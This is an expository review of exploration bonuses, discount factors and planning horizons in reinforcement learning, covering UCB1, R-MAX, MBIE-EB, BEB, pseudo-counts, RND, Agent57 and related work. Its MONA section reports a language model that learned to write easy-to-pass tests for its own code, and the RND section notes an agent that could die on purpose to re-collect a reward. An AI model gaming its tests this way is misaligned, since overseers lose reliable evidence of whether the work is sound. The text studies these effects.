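When Norman and Clune lowered the first arm's reward from 0.5 to 0, RL² earned 117.9, more than twice as much as before, because exploring no longer meant giving up a reliable reward.

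These agents stop exploring before they learn to exploit what they find. At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random. If it finds a good arm, it doesn't reliably go back to it, so exploring lowers its total reward, and training makes it explore less. It then finds fewer good arms and has little chance to learn to return to them, so exploring continues to lower its reward.

The maze shows how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose that it returns to a known treasure with probability q in each later attempt, and otherwise earns nothing. Visiting a goal in the first attempt is then worth

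−0.4 + 0.3q(δ + δ² + δ³).

Even at δ = 1, this is positive only if q is above 0.44. An agent that can't yet use what it finds behaves like one with a short horizon, because a low q reduces the value of later attempts just as a low δ does. But a low q can be temporary. The best policy at δ = 1 still explores, and the agent fails to learn it only because early in training, while q is still low, exploring doesn't increase its return.

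In the maze experiment, RL² and another method, VariBAD, learned to spin on the spot and earned 0 in every run. A third method, HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades during training, averaged 0.07. First-Explore earned 0.47 out of a possible 0.64.

In a related task, an agent has to search a dark grid for treasures among traps that carry a penalty. RL² and VariBAD soon learned to stay still. HyperX moved more while its exploration bonus lasted, then mostly stopped too. Training HyperX for ten times as long delayed this but did not prevent it.

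First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies. The exploiting policy uses the record of earlier exploration to get as much reward as it can in a single attempt. The exploring policy gets credit only when the exploiting policy does better afterwards, so its own losses don't count against it. Norman and Clune use total reward across all attempts only after training, to choose how many attempts the agent should explore for before it switches to exploiting. They test different numbers and keep the one that gives the highest total.

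The exploring policy accounts for only the next exploiting attempt, so it may miss discoveries that take several attempts to prepare. Negative rewards also don't affect how it explores. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that makes dangerous mistakes while trying out a new recipe.

LaMer trained directly on the weighted total of its attempts and still learned to use them. The original model, Qwen3-4B, was not already good at learning from its failures. Before training, it solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts when it reflected between them, and 12.9% when it didn't. A more likely explanation is that an exploratory first attempt sacrificed little reward, because the model solved less than 7% of the tasks on its first attempt and a failure earned 0 rather than a penalty.

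A more capable model would give up more by exploring, because it succeeds more often on its first attempt, but it may also be better at using what it finds. The language-agent experiments described here trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they can't show which effect is larger. Xiao and colleagues leave the study of meta-reinforcement learning with frontier models to future work.

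## Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus is extra reward, or extra estimated value, for actions the agent has rarely tried or states it has rarely visited. It can make an agent explore even when its horizon is too short for the information to be worth gathering.

In the earlier choice between a known reward of 0.9 and an untested option with a 1% chance of always giving 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 never tries the untested option. A bonus of 0.8 for the first try is enough to make it do so. A bonus of 0.9 would be enough even at γ = 0, when the agent gives no weight to what it learns. The agent collects the bonus once and then goes back to maximising ordinary reward.

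When rewards are noisy, one try isn't enough to judge an action, so the bonus has to last until the agent has good evidence and then become too small to affect its choices.

### Upper confidence bounds

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyse a rule called UCB1 for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent pulls every arm once. After that, it always pulls the arm with the highest value of

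average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is the bonus. It shrinks when the agent pulls the arm and grows slowly while the agent pulls others. The sum is an upper confidence bound, meaning that the arm's true average is very unlikely to be higher.

The growth of ln t prevents the permanent mistakes described earlier. Suppose again that a known option succeeds 60% of the time and the agent has to assess an unknown one. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent abandons the unknown option for good after one failure. Suppose instead that the agent adds a UCB1 bonus to the unknown option, but none to the known option because it has nothing to learn about it. If the agent starts by taking each option once and the unknown option always fails, the agent tries the unknown option 16 times, takes the known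 one for one step, and then tries the unknown one again. In a million steps, it tries the unknown option only about 77 times, at a total loss of about 46.

UCB1's regret over N pulls is at most the sum, over the worse arms, of

8 ln N / Δ + 4.3Δ,

where Δ is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. The proof considers what must be true when the agent pulls a worse arm. Either one of the two averages is off by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap. Errors that large are rare, and the bonus falls to half the gap once the agent has pulled the worse arm 8 ln N/Δ² times.

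For two arms that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, UCB1's guarantee limits expected regret to about 1,100 successes over a million pulls. An agent that settles on the worse arm gets about 100,000 fewer successes than one that always pulls the better arm. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any strategy that does well on every bandit of this kind. Their lower bound for these two arms is about 4.9 ln N, where N is the number of pulls, compared with 80 ln N in UCB1's guarantee.

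The discount factor doesn't appear in UCB1. This suits a designer who cares about total reward over a long deployment, but UCB1 explores far too much for an agent with γ = 0.9. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, derive a bonus from the discounted objective instead. They approximate the Bayes-optimal solution for small uncertainty, scoring each option by its expected immediate reward plus a "learning premium". The premium represents the value of information to the discounted agent, so it can't make up for a discount factor that is too low for the designer's purposes.

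Auer and colleagues also tried a version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance of each arm. It did substantially better in essentially all their experiments, but they couldn't prove a bound for it. An ε-greedy agent whose ε falls in proportion to 1/t was almost always the best when they tuned it optimally, but its performance deteriorated quickly when they didn't. A single random action is enough to test any arm of a bandit, whereas in most other environments the agent first has to reach the place where it can run the test.

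### R-MAX

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, handle this by planning with an optimistic model. Their agent

1. starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to an imaginary place that pays the maximum reward for ever;
2. computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it;
3. records the reward and next state each time it takes an action;
4. replaces the imaginary outcome of an action with the observed frequencies once it has enough records, and plans again.

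If the plan stays among actions that the agent has tried often, the model is accurate for those actions. The plan must then be nearly optimal in the real environment, because the optimistic model doesn't underestimate the alternatives. Otherwise, the plan has a fair chance of reaching an action that the agent hasn't tried enough. The agent can reach such actions only a limited number of times, because it has finitely many actions to learn about.

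Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent comes within 2ε of the best average reward among policies that get close to their long-run average within T steps. The number of steps the agent needs is polynomial in the size of the problem, in T and in 1/ε. T acts as a horizon, because the comparison excludes policies that take longer. The guarantee is also very loose. With ten states, rewards up to 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm must record an action in a state 64 trillion times before it uses those records in its model.

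*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) describes a version of the exploration bonus for discounted reward. Until the agent has tried an action m times in a state, it values that action there at 1/(1−γ), the most that any policy could earn if rewards are at most 1.

In the far-site example, this version of optimism makes the agent explore only if γ is high enough. Home gives a reward of 1 per step. The site, 100 steps away, has a 0.2 probability of giving 10 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Suppose the agent knows the road and knows that no reward exceeds 10. It then values the unvisited site as if it were certain to be good, so it goes at any γ above 0.9772, the threshold for a site known to be good. The Bayes-optimal agent needs a γ above 0.9915. At γ = 0.985, only the optimistic agent goes. At γ = 0.97 it stays at home too, because the discounted reward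 from even the best possible site is less than the reward from staying.

A designer could make the agent go at γ = 0.97 by setting the maximum reward it assumes to 100. Exaggerating the maximum has the same effect as adding a larger bonus, and it also makes the agent spend longer on everything else it hasn't tried.

### A bonus inside the plan

R-MAX treats an action as completely unknown until the m-th try and as completely known afterwards. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, replace this switch with a gradual one. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB, solves the equations

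Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + β/√n(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the next state),

where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, r̂ is the average reward observed so far and n is the number of tries. The expectation uses the observed frequencies of the next states, and each state's value is its highest Q. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

The agent plans with the bonus as part of its reward, so the bonus raises the value of every earlier state from which the agent can reach the rarely tried action. A UCB1-style bonus that affected only the choice between actions in the current state would give the agent no reason to move towards an untried action elsewhere.

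For their theorem, Strehl and Littman set

β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2) / (1−γ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of tries after which the agent stops updating its model of an action, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The factor 1/(1−γ) is there because one surprising transition can change the value of the whole future, which may be as large as 1/(1−γ).

MBIE-EB then acts within ε of the optimum on all but roughly

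S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, with probability at least 1−δ. Researchers call an algorithm PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct", if it has a polynomial bound of this kind. R-MAX has the same bound. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by a million. Part of this increase comes from measuring ε in total discounted reward, whose maximum also rises with γ. If ε is instead a fixed share of that maximum, the exponent is 3 and the bound rises by a factor of 1,000.

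The bound goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, which *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out in arguing for bonuses designed for undiscounted reward. A low γ gives a much better bound, but the standard of comparison in the theorem is the best policy for the agent's own γ. An agent with γ = 0.97 that stays at home even though it knows the far site is good makes no mistakes by this standard.

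The theoretical bonus is also far too large to use. With ten states, two actions, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, β is about 370, although no reward exceeds 1. The bonus falls to 0.01 only after the agent has tried the same action in the same state about 1.3 billion times. In experiments, researchers tune β instead. Rao and Whiteson, who propose an alternative called V-MAX, object that MBIE needs careful tuning. They also argue that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration within each state is random.

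Both algorithms assume that the environment stays the same. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ (1990) allows for change by basing its bonus on how long ago the agent last tried an action. The bonus grows again while the agent does other things, so the agent keeps checking for changes, such as a door that opens long after the agent starts learning. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes Dyna-Q+ as probably the first use of an exploration bonus in a Markov decision process.

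### How fast a bonus can fade

*Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) studies a bonus that shrinks faster, β/(1+n), where n includes the imaginary observations that represent the agent's prior. The agent maximises total reward over the next H steps. It plans with its current average beliefs plus the bonus, and ignores that its beliefs will change.

One more observation of an action changes the agent's predictions about it by at most 2/(1+n) in total. With rewards between 0 and 1, Kolter and Ng show that a bonus of 2H²/(1+n) is an upper bound on the value of information, meaning what a Bayes-optimal agent could gain over H steps by updating its beliefs. Their algorithm, BEB, performs within ε of the Bayes-optimal agent on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

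An exploration bonus that shrinks too quickly provably can't guarantee nearly optimal behaviour in the true environment. For any bonus of at most β/nᵖ, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state and p is above 1/2, there is an environment in which the agent has more than a 15% chance of falling short of the optimal value by at least a fixed amount on infinitely many steps.

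The proof uses a bandit with two options. The first succeeds 75% of the time, which the agent has to learn. The second has a slightly lower success rate, which the agent already knows. After n tries, bad luck typically makes the first option's observed success rate too low by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A bonus proportional to 1/n eventually becomes smaller than this error. For example, with a bonus of 1/n and a known success rate of 70.3%, the agent has at least a 16% chance of abandoning the better option by its 22nd try. The agent then learns nothing more about that option, so the bonus stays the same and the agent never goes back.

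| Algorithm | Treatment of little-tried actions | Standard of comparison | Steps on which it may fall short by more than ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX (discounted) | Highest possible value until the m-th try | Best policy at the agent's γ | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
| MBIE-EB | Bonus of β/√n | Best policy at the agent's γ | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) |
| BEB | Bonus of β/(1+n) | Bayes-optimal agent over H steps | SAH⁶/ε² |

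The result shows how Bayesian exploration over a finite horizon of H steps can lead to incomplete learning. After n tries of an option, the agent's uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but what the agent can gain from one more try within H steps shrinks faster, so it stops trying the option while that option could still be better. Kolter and Ng point out that such an agent gains nothing from exploration that can't help within the horizon.

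The guaranteed loss in their proof is small. With β = 2H², it is 3/(128H²) per step, or 0.00065 for H = 6, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. A Bayes-optimal agent can make larger mistakes than this, because the bonus of 2H²/(1+n) makes BEB explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent. But BEB's guarantee doesn't help a designer whose agent has too short a horizon, because an agent that copied the Bayes-optimal one and never visited the far site would satisfy the guarantee.

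Kolter and Ng tested BEB on a chain of five states with H = 6, averaging over 500 runs. When they tuned β for each algorithm, BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB, and the best value was 2.5 for both. The theoretical value of β for BEB, 72, was much too high. They call the test extremely small, and settling on a worse policy wasn't a serious problem in it.

### Discounting the bonus

In a bandit, the agent collects the bonus immediately. To collect the bonus at the far site, an agent first has to walk 100 steps, so the bonus is worth less to an agent with a lower γ.

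Suppose the agent receives a bonus B once, on its first arrival at the site. Let x = γ¹⁰⁰ as before. The value of going to look is now

(2x + 0.8x²)/(1−γ) + Bx,

and staying is worth 1/(1−γ). The agent goes if

B > (1 − 2x − 0.8x²) / (x(1−γ)).

| γ | Bonus needed for the first trip | Value of going back to a good site, without a bonus (staying at home = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 376,000 | 0.0003 |
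| 0.97 | 633 | 0.48 |
| 0.985 | 157 | 2.21 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 3.66 |
| 0.995 | None | 6.06 |

At γ = 0.985 the agent needs a bonus of about 157, although the site gives a reward of at most 10 per step. At γ = 0.97 it needs about 633. A shorter horizon requires a larger bonus, and the designer can't calculate its size without knowing the distance.

Suppose that both agents receive their bonus, find that the site is good, and stay there. The designer then returns them to their starting position at home. The bonus is used up, but both agents remember the site. The agent with γ = 0.985 walks back, because the trip is now worth more than twice as much as staying at home, so the bonus has fixed its failure to explore. The agent with γ = 0.97 still stays at home, because its discount factor makes the trip worth less than staying. This is a planning failure, which an exploration bonus can't fix.

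Without the reset, the second agent would have kept earning 10 per step, because leaving a good site isn't worthwhile at any γ. A single bonus can therefore be enough if the agent needs to make the difficult journey only once, but in a task that restarts, the agent has to prefer the journey every time.

If the designer kept giving a bonus on every arrival, 368 would be enough at γ = 0.97 to bring the agent back to a site it has already learned is good. But the agent would then step off the site and back on forever, because each repetition takes two steps, gives up at most 20 in reward and earns 368. A bonus that shrinks with each arrival avoids this distortion, but eventually becomes too small to bring the agent back. With a bonus of 700/√n for the n-th arrival and a reset after each arrival, the agent makes three trips and then stays at home permanently.

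### Why random actions are no substitute

Random actions don't depend on the horizon. This seems to be an advantage over bonuses, but it also means a longer horizon can't improve them.

Suppose an agent moves along a chain of N positions. At each one, one of two actions moves it forward and the other ends the attempt. The only reward is at the end. An agent that acts at random reaches it with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which for N = 20 is about one in a million per attempt, whatever the value of γ.

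An optimistic agent that trusts a single observation of each action solves the same chain within 21 attempts. One observation is enough because the chain has no randomness. On each attempt, the agent uses what it already knows to reach an action it hasn't tried. Each position has only one wrong action, and the agent takes it at most once, so at most 20 attempts can fail before one succeeds.

Osband and colleagues (2016) use the term "deep exploration" for exploration directed over several time steps. The agent takes actions that may teach it nothing themselves in order to reach a state where it can learn something. Their method, Bootstrapped DQN, is similar to Thompson sampling. The agent trains several value estimates on different samples of its experience and follows one of them for a whole episode.

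Deep exploration still depends on γ when the agent has another source of reward. Suppose home pays 1 per step and an optimistic agent believes that any untried action might pay 10 per step forever. It will leave home for an untried action up to 152 steps away at γ = 0.985, but only up to 75 steps away at γ = 0.97. Optimism makes the agent search everywhere within this range, including places it can't return from.

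### Counting without repeats

In a large environment, the agent may never see the same state twice. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* notes that every new image from a game or a camera then has a count of 0 and gets the same bonus. The agent therefore can't use counts to tell which images are really unfamiliar.

Bellemare and colleagues proposed a solution in 2016, the pseudo-count. They train a model to estimate how probable each image is, given everything the agent has seen. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model behaved like a simple count, with this image making up N of n observations, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N+1)/(n+1). Solving these two equations for N gives

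N = ρ(1−ρ′)/(ρ′−ρ).

If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the image counts as having occurred about once before. If it rises only from 1% to 1.01%, the pseudo-count, N, is about 99. The agent's bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, as in MBIE-EB.

The main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb, jump and collect keys for a long time before earning much reward. With the bonus, the agent reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, compared with 2 without it. But these methods lack MBIE-EB's guarantees. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* points out that researchers tune β for each task. The accuracy of the count also depends on the model used to estimate it.

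Random network distillation, introduced by Burda and colleagues in 2018, uses two neural networks instead of estimating probabilities. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the images that the agent sees. The second network's error is small on familiar images and larger on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

Burda and colleagues estimated the value of the bonus and the value of the game's own reward separately and then added them, which let them use a different discount factor for each. Their agent did best on Montezuma's Revenge with γ = 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 made the results worse. This is probably because the agent keeps encountering slightly unfamiliar images, so it can follow the bonus with a fairly short horizon. The game's own rewards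 are much further apart and need a longer one. Agent57, a later Atari agent, learns which of several combinations of bonus and discount factor to use.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (Burda et al., 2018) includes bonuses from later games when estimating the agent's future bonuses. If the estimate stopped at the end of each game, the agent would treat dying as the loss of all later bonuses, and it would avoid risky jumps that might lead to new rooms. The estimate of the game's own rewards does stop at the end of each game. Otherwise, the agent might learn to collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and collect it again.

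### Attraction to noise

A bonus can also reward the agent for looking at something random. The standard example is a television that shows unpredictable pictures. An agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next picture may watch forever, because it never learns to predict the pictures.

MBIE-EB doesn't have this problem in a small environment. Its bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action in a given state, so the bonus for watching the television shrinks with repetition, however random the pictures are. The problem arises when the pictures are part of the state and each one counts as new. Random network distillation avoids one version of the problem because the agent predicts the output of a fixed network rather than a random event, but pictures unlike any it has seen still earn a bonus.

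*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-TeC, a method whose exploration bonus depends on how well the current state and action predict later states. C-TeC trains two networks. One turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a second state. Training makes the two lists similar if the second state followed the first and dissimilar if it came from elsewhere in the agent's experience. The bonus is the distance between the two lists when the second state is a later one, so it is large when later states are hard to predict from the current state and action.

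A discount factor, γ, determines how far ahead "later" is. The method picks a later state by choosing a delay at random, and the probability of each delay falls by a factor of γ per step. At γ = 0.99, most of the states it picks lie within the next 100 steps. So γ affects both what counts as interesting and how much weight the agent gives to future bonuses.

Random noise doesn't help the networks recognise which states belong together, so they learn to ignore it if it has the same distribution at every step. In a test with a noisy television, Mohamed and colleagues found that the agent explored equally well with and without the noise. Unlike a count, the bonus would be highest, if the networks were perfectly accurate, for actions that can lead to many different states the agent has already visited. New states join this set when the agent happens to reach them.

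Mohamed and colleagues report that C-TeC matched or exceeded the best earlier methods at covering the state space in simulated mazes, a robotic manipulation task and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. However, the method stopped working well when they replaced its two networks with a single one, and the best measure of distance differed between environments. The agents received no task reward in these experiments, so the results don't show how much the bonus would distort their behaviour if they had a task to do.

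Bonuses based on exact counts are still useful in small enough environments. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends MBIE-EB to tasks in which the agent can't always see its reward, as when a person only sometimes checks a robot's work. In such tasks, an ordinary agent might ignore a good action because it has never seen that action's reward. The extended algorithm still has a polynomial bound on the experience it needs, and it also covers tasks in which some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does.

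## Why designers choose short horizons and how they lengthen them

Raising the discount factor γ is the simplest way to lengthen an agent's horizon, but designers often keep it low on purpose. One reason is that discounting is mathematically convenient. Another is that an agent plans with estimates of its environment, and errors in those estimates do more damage the further ahead it plans. A policy computed with a lower γ can therefore collect more reward, even by the designer's long-run measure.

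### Bias and estimation error

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analyse this trade-off with two discount factors. The designer's objective uses γₑ, while the agent plans with γ, which the designer may set lower. The agent sees n outcomes of every action in every state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Its loss is how far this policy falls short of the best one in the real environment, measured with γₑ.

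If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1−δ the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ)/((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + 2/(1−γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Π is the number of policies that are optimal for the given rewards and γ under at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term, the bias, equals the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ), which is the most the neglected later rewards can add up to. It is zero when γ = γₑ and grows as γ falls.

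The second term is the estimation error, which grows roughly with the square of the agent's effective horizon. An error in a transition probability can change the estimated value of the next state by as much as the total reward over a whole horizon, and such errors can occur at every step of the horizon.

The count Π also rises with γ. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (barring ties), the one that always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, no policy drops out of the set of candidates, and close to 1 the set contains at least Aˢ⁻² of the Aˢ possible policies, where s is the number of states. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best only through luck in the data, a problem called overfitting in other branches of machine learning.

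The table gives the rounded bound on the loss for ten states, two actions, γₑ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and Π = 1,024, the number of all possible policies. No policy can lose more than 100, so a bound above 100 is no guarantee.

| γ | Effective horizon | Bias | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 100,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 91 |
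| 0.97 | 33 | 67 | 125 | 85 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 522 | 165 | 52 |

If N is the agent's effective horizon and e is the square root in the formula, the bound is 100 − N + 2N²e, which is smallest at N = 1/(4e). That gives a horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 samples of each action, 30 steps with 100,000, and the full 100 steps only above about 1.1 million. To double the horizon, the agent needs four times as much data.

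Real problems require much less data than this bound suggests before a longer horizon helps. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, computed the bound for random environments of the same size, and also found that it supports using the full horizon only above about 900,000 samples. In their experiments on such environments, the best γ already rose noticeably when the data increased from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each.

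Jiang and colleagues had run the same experiment on 1,000 random environments. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all of them. But its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, even though γₑ was 0.99. These environments have only ten states, and each action leads at random to one of five of them, so no state is far away and an agent that looks three steps ahead misses little. A γ of 0.65 would be far too low for the far site, which is 100 steps from home, however little data the agent had.

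The effect also occurs without a learned model. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate simulator but limited the number of simulated runs before each decision. The planner earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

### Discounting as regularisation

Petrik and Scherrer had made a related point in 2008 about the error that arises when a planner can only approximate the values of states, as in Tetris, where there are too many positions to list. They showed that a lower discount factor can improve the resulting policy when the approximation is poor, especially if rewards are infrequent.

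Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does inside a learning algorithm. Regularisation means restraining a learner so that it doesn't fit its data too closely, often by penalising large numbers in its model. They consider temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value V of a state after each observed step. Using γ instead of γₑ gives exactly the same sequence of estimates as using γₑ with an added penalty of

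λV², where λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ),

provided that the rewards are multiplied by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. With γₑ = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty applies each time the agent visits a state, so it restrains the estimates for familiar states most and leaves unvisited states alone.

In tests with simulated robots, Amit and colleagues allowed the learner at most 200,000 steps and scored it on undiscounted reward. The best γ was around 0.99 with all 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer. A penalty on the size of the network's weights sometimes helped more than a lower γ and sometimes less. In small grid worlds, the two methods worked about equally well, and combining them worked better than either alone.

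So a designer with little data has alternatives to a short horizon. Arumugam and colleagues, for example, kept the full γ but planned as if the agent would take a random action with probability ε at each step, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to errors in the model. Much as with a lower γ, intermediate values of ε worked best, and less randomness was needed as data accumulated.

Their bound on the reward this planner gives up is also nearly the same as the bias from multiplying γ by 1−ε, but in practice the two can be very different. If random steps go forwards and backwards equally often, ε = 0.1 lengthens the walk to the far site from 100 steps to about 111. Cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.89 makes a reward there worth less than a hundred-thousandth of its undiscounted value.

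### When the agent can't see everything

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, study which environments make a short horizon less harmful. Their bound on the bias it introduces is small if actions have little influence on the next state or if all states have similar values. Some recommendation systems meet the first condition, because today's suggestion hardly affects how the user will respond to tomorrow's.

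They argue that hiding information from the agent often has the same effect. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each, then merged states so that the agent saw only eight, six, four, two or one. When the agent could distinguish fewer states, its best policy tended to stop changing at a lower discount factor. When all ten looked alike, γ = 0 was enough.

They also trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart, with ten agents for each combination of γ and sensor noise. With accurate sensors, the highest γ, 0.98, worked best. With moderate noise, lower values of γ could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any γ.

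The agent in the experiments with merged states sees only its latest observation and remembers nothing, which limits what those experiments show about exploration. In the earlier choice between a known reward of 0.9 and an untested option, whether that option is good is a hidden fact about the environment. An agent without memory can't use the result of a test, so it should always take the known option, and γ = 0 is as good as any other value. An agent with memory can use the result, but a test is worthwhile only if its effective horizon is at least 891 steps. For an agent that can learn about hidden information, that information may be the main reason to look far ahead.

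### Where the data came from

A short-sighted agent can fail to explore only if it chooses the actions during data collection. Most of the evidence for low discount factors comes from settings where something else chose the actions.

*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to a series of related tasks. The agent combines samples from the current task with an average over earlier tasks. As this improves its model, the best γ rises, so the paper recommends lengthening the horizon as the agent gains experience.

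| Work | Source of the data | Did the short-sighted agent collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Petrik and Scherrer | A given model with approximate values | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Random actions | No |
| Arumugam and colleagues, tests of γ | Random actions | No |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | A simulator that samples every action equally | No |
| Amit and colleagues, value estimation | Random actions | No |
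| Amit and colleagues, control tasks | The learner, with added random actions | Yes |
| Lefebvre and Durand, theory | Any source | Not specified |
| Lefebvre and Durand, pole balancing | The learner | Yes |

Exploration failures are unlikely in the tasks from the three lower rows that involve a learner or leave the source open. The grid worlds of Amit and colleagues have only 16 cells, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time whatever its γ. Their robot experiments begin with 10,000 steps of pure exploration. In pole balancing, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until the pole falls, so there is no distant reward to miss.

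Raising γ as data accumulate can also fail badly when the agent gathers the data itself, because a short horizon can keep it from collecting the data that would justify a longer one. In the bound, n is the number of samples of each action. The far-site agent with γ = 0.985 never leaves home, so n stays at zero for the actions available away from home, and the bound never justifies a longer horizon.

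Cross-validation doesn't break this loop. Jiang and colleagues suggest fitting a model to part of the data, testing policies for several values of γ on the rest, and keeping the best value. In their experiments this came close to the best fixed γ at every sample size. But if the agent has never walked to the far site, neither part of the data contains the trip, so the test gives no grounds for selecting a higher γ.

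### A safety reason for short horizons

Some designers want a short horizon because an agent trained with a long one can learn to prepare undesirable behaviour several steps ahead. *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes optimising each step separately, so that the agent gets no credit for reward that arrives at later steps. An overseer provides the foresight by approving or disapproving of each action according to how useful it is likely to be in future.

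In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training over both steps rewarded the model for writing tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed that incentive by not counting success in the second step towards the reward for the first.

The drawback is that the overseer, rather than the agent, now decides whether to explore. The agent can't learn a good long-term plan from its results if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan as good. In the far-site example, the agent gives up a reward of 1 on each step of the walk, so the overseer's approval must favour walking by more than 1 on all 100 steps. An overseer who thinks the trip is worthwhile can get even an agent with γ = 0 to make it, but if the overseer has never considered the site, the agent will stay at home however long it trains.

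### Raising γ during training

A designer can start with a low γ while the agent's estimates are poor and raise it later. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules to 1997. The best-known example comes from the training of OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In a 2018 training run, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions a second, this lengthened the effective horizon from 67 seconds to 7.4 minutes. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions.

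OpenAI later continued training a strong agent with longer horizons, and the agent won more games, though each further increase helped less. But lengthening the horizon makes learning harder. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 500 at γ = 0.998 and 3,333 at γ = 0.9997, so the network has to relearn the scale of its estimates. If rewards vary independently, the variance of the total also rises nearly sevenfold.

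This kind of schedule can end an exploration failure because γ rises with training time, whether or not the agent has data about the actions it neglects. A Bayes-optimal agent would set off for the far site as soon as γ passed 0.9915. An agent that explores only through random actions doesn't benefit this way, and if little randomness remains by the time γ is high, it may have few ways left to discover anything.

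### Several discount factors at once

An agent can learn with several discount factors instead of one. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, was the first agent to exceed a standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. It trained 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 and different weights on its exploration bonus. A bandit algorithm picked the policy to follow in each episode. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience for the slowest game, Skiing.

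Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how the best γ depends on the task. In a grid world, their agent had to collect 40 items from two clusters. They tested ten discount factors, nine with effective horizons that doubled from 2 to 512 steps and one with no discounting. The best horizon was 16 steps when the items lay close together and 32 when they were more spread out. With fewer items in each cluster, longer horizons did better.

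These horizons are very short for a task that allows 5,000 steps, but the agent doesn't need to plan the whole route if the next item is usually nearby. In another task with one large goal, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well. In a third task, where four rooms held smaller rewards and a jackpot disappeared after a time limit, a horizon of 128 steps worked best.

One method keeps a separate table of action values for each of ten discount factors γ. A small network gives each table a weight, which can differ from state to state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. Training adjusts the weights so that this average predicts undiscounted reward. The designer no longer has to pick a γ for each task, but the agent has to learn ten sets of values.

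Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on the three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each, with ten random seeds. It earned 36 to 40 of 40 possible points and always learned to reach the jackpot, even with some discount factors at which an ordinary agent failed. It collected the smaller rewards less reliably. In the last task, with five of the seeds, it put most of its weight on discount factors that work poorly on their own.

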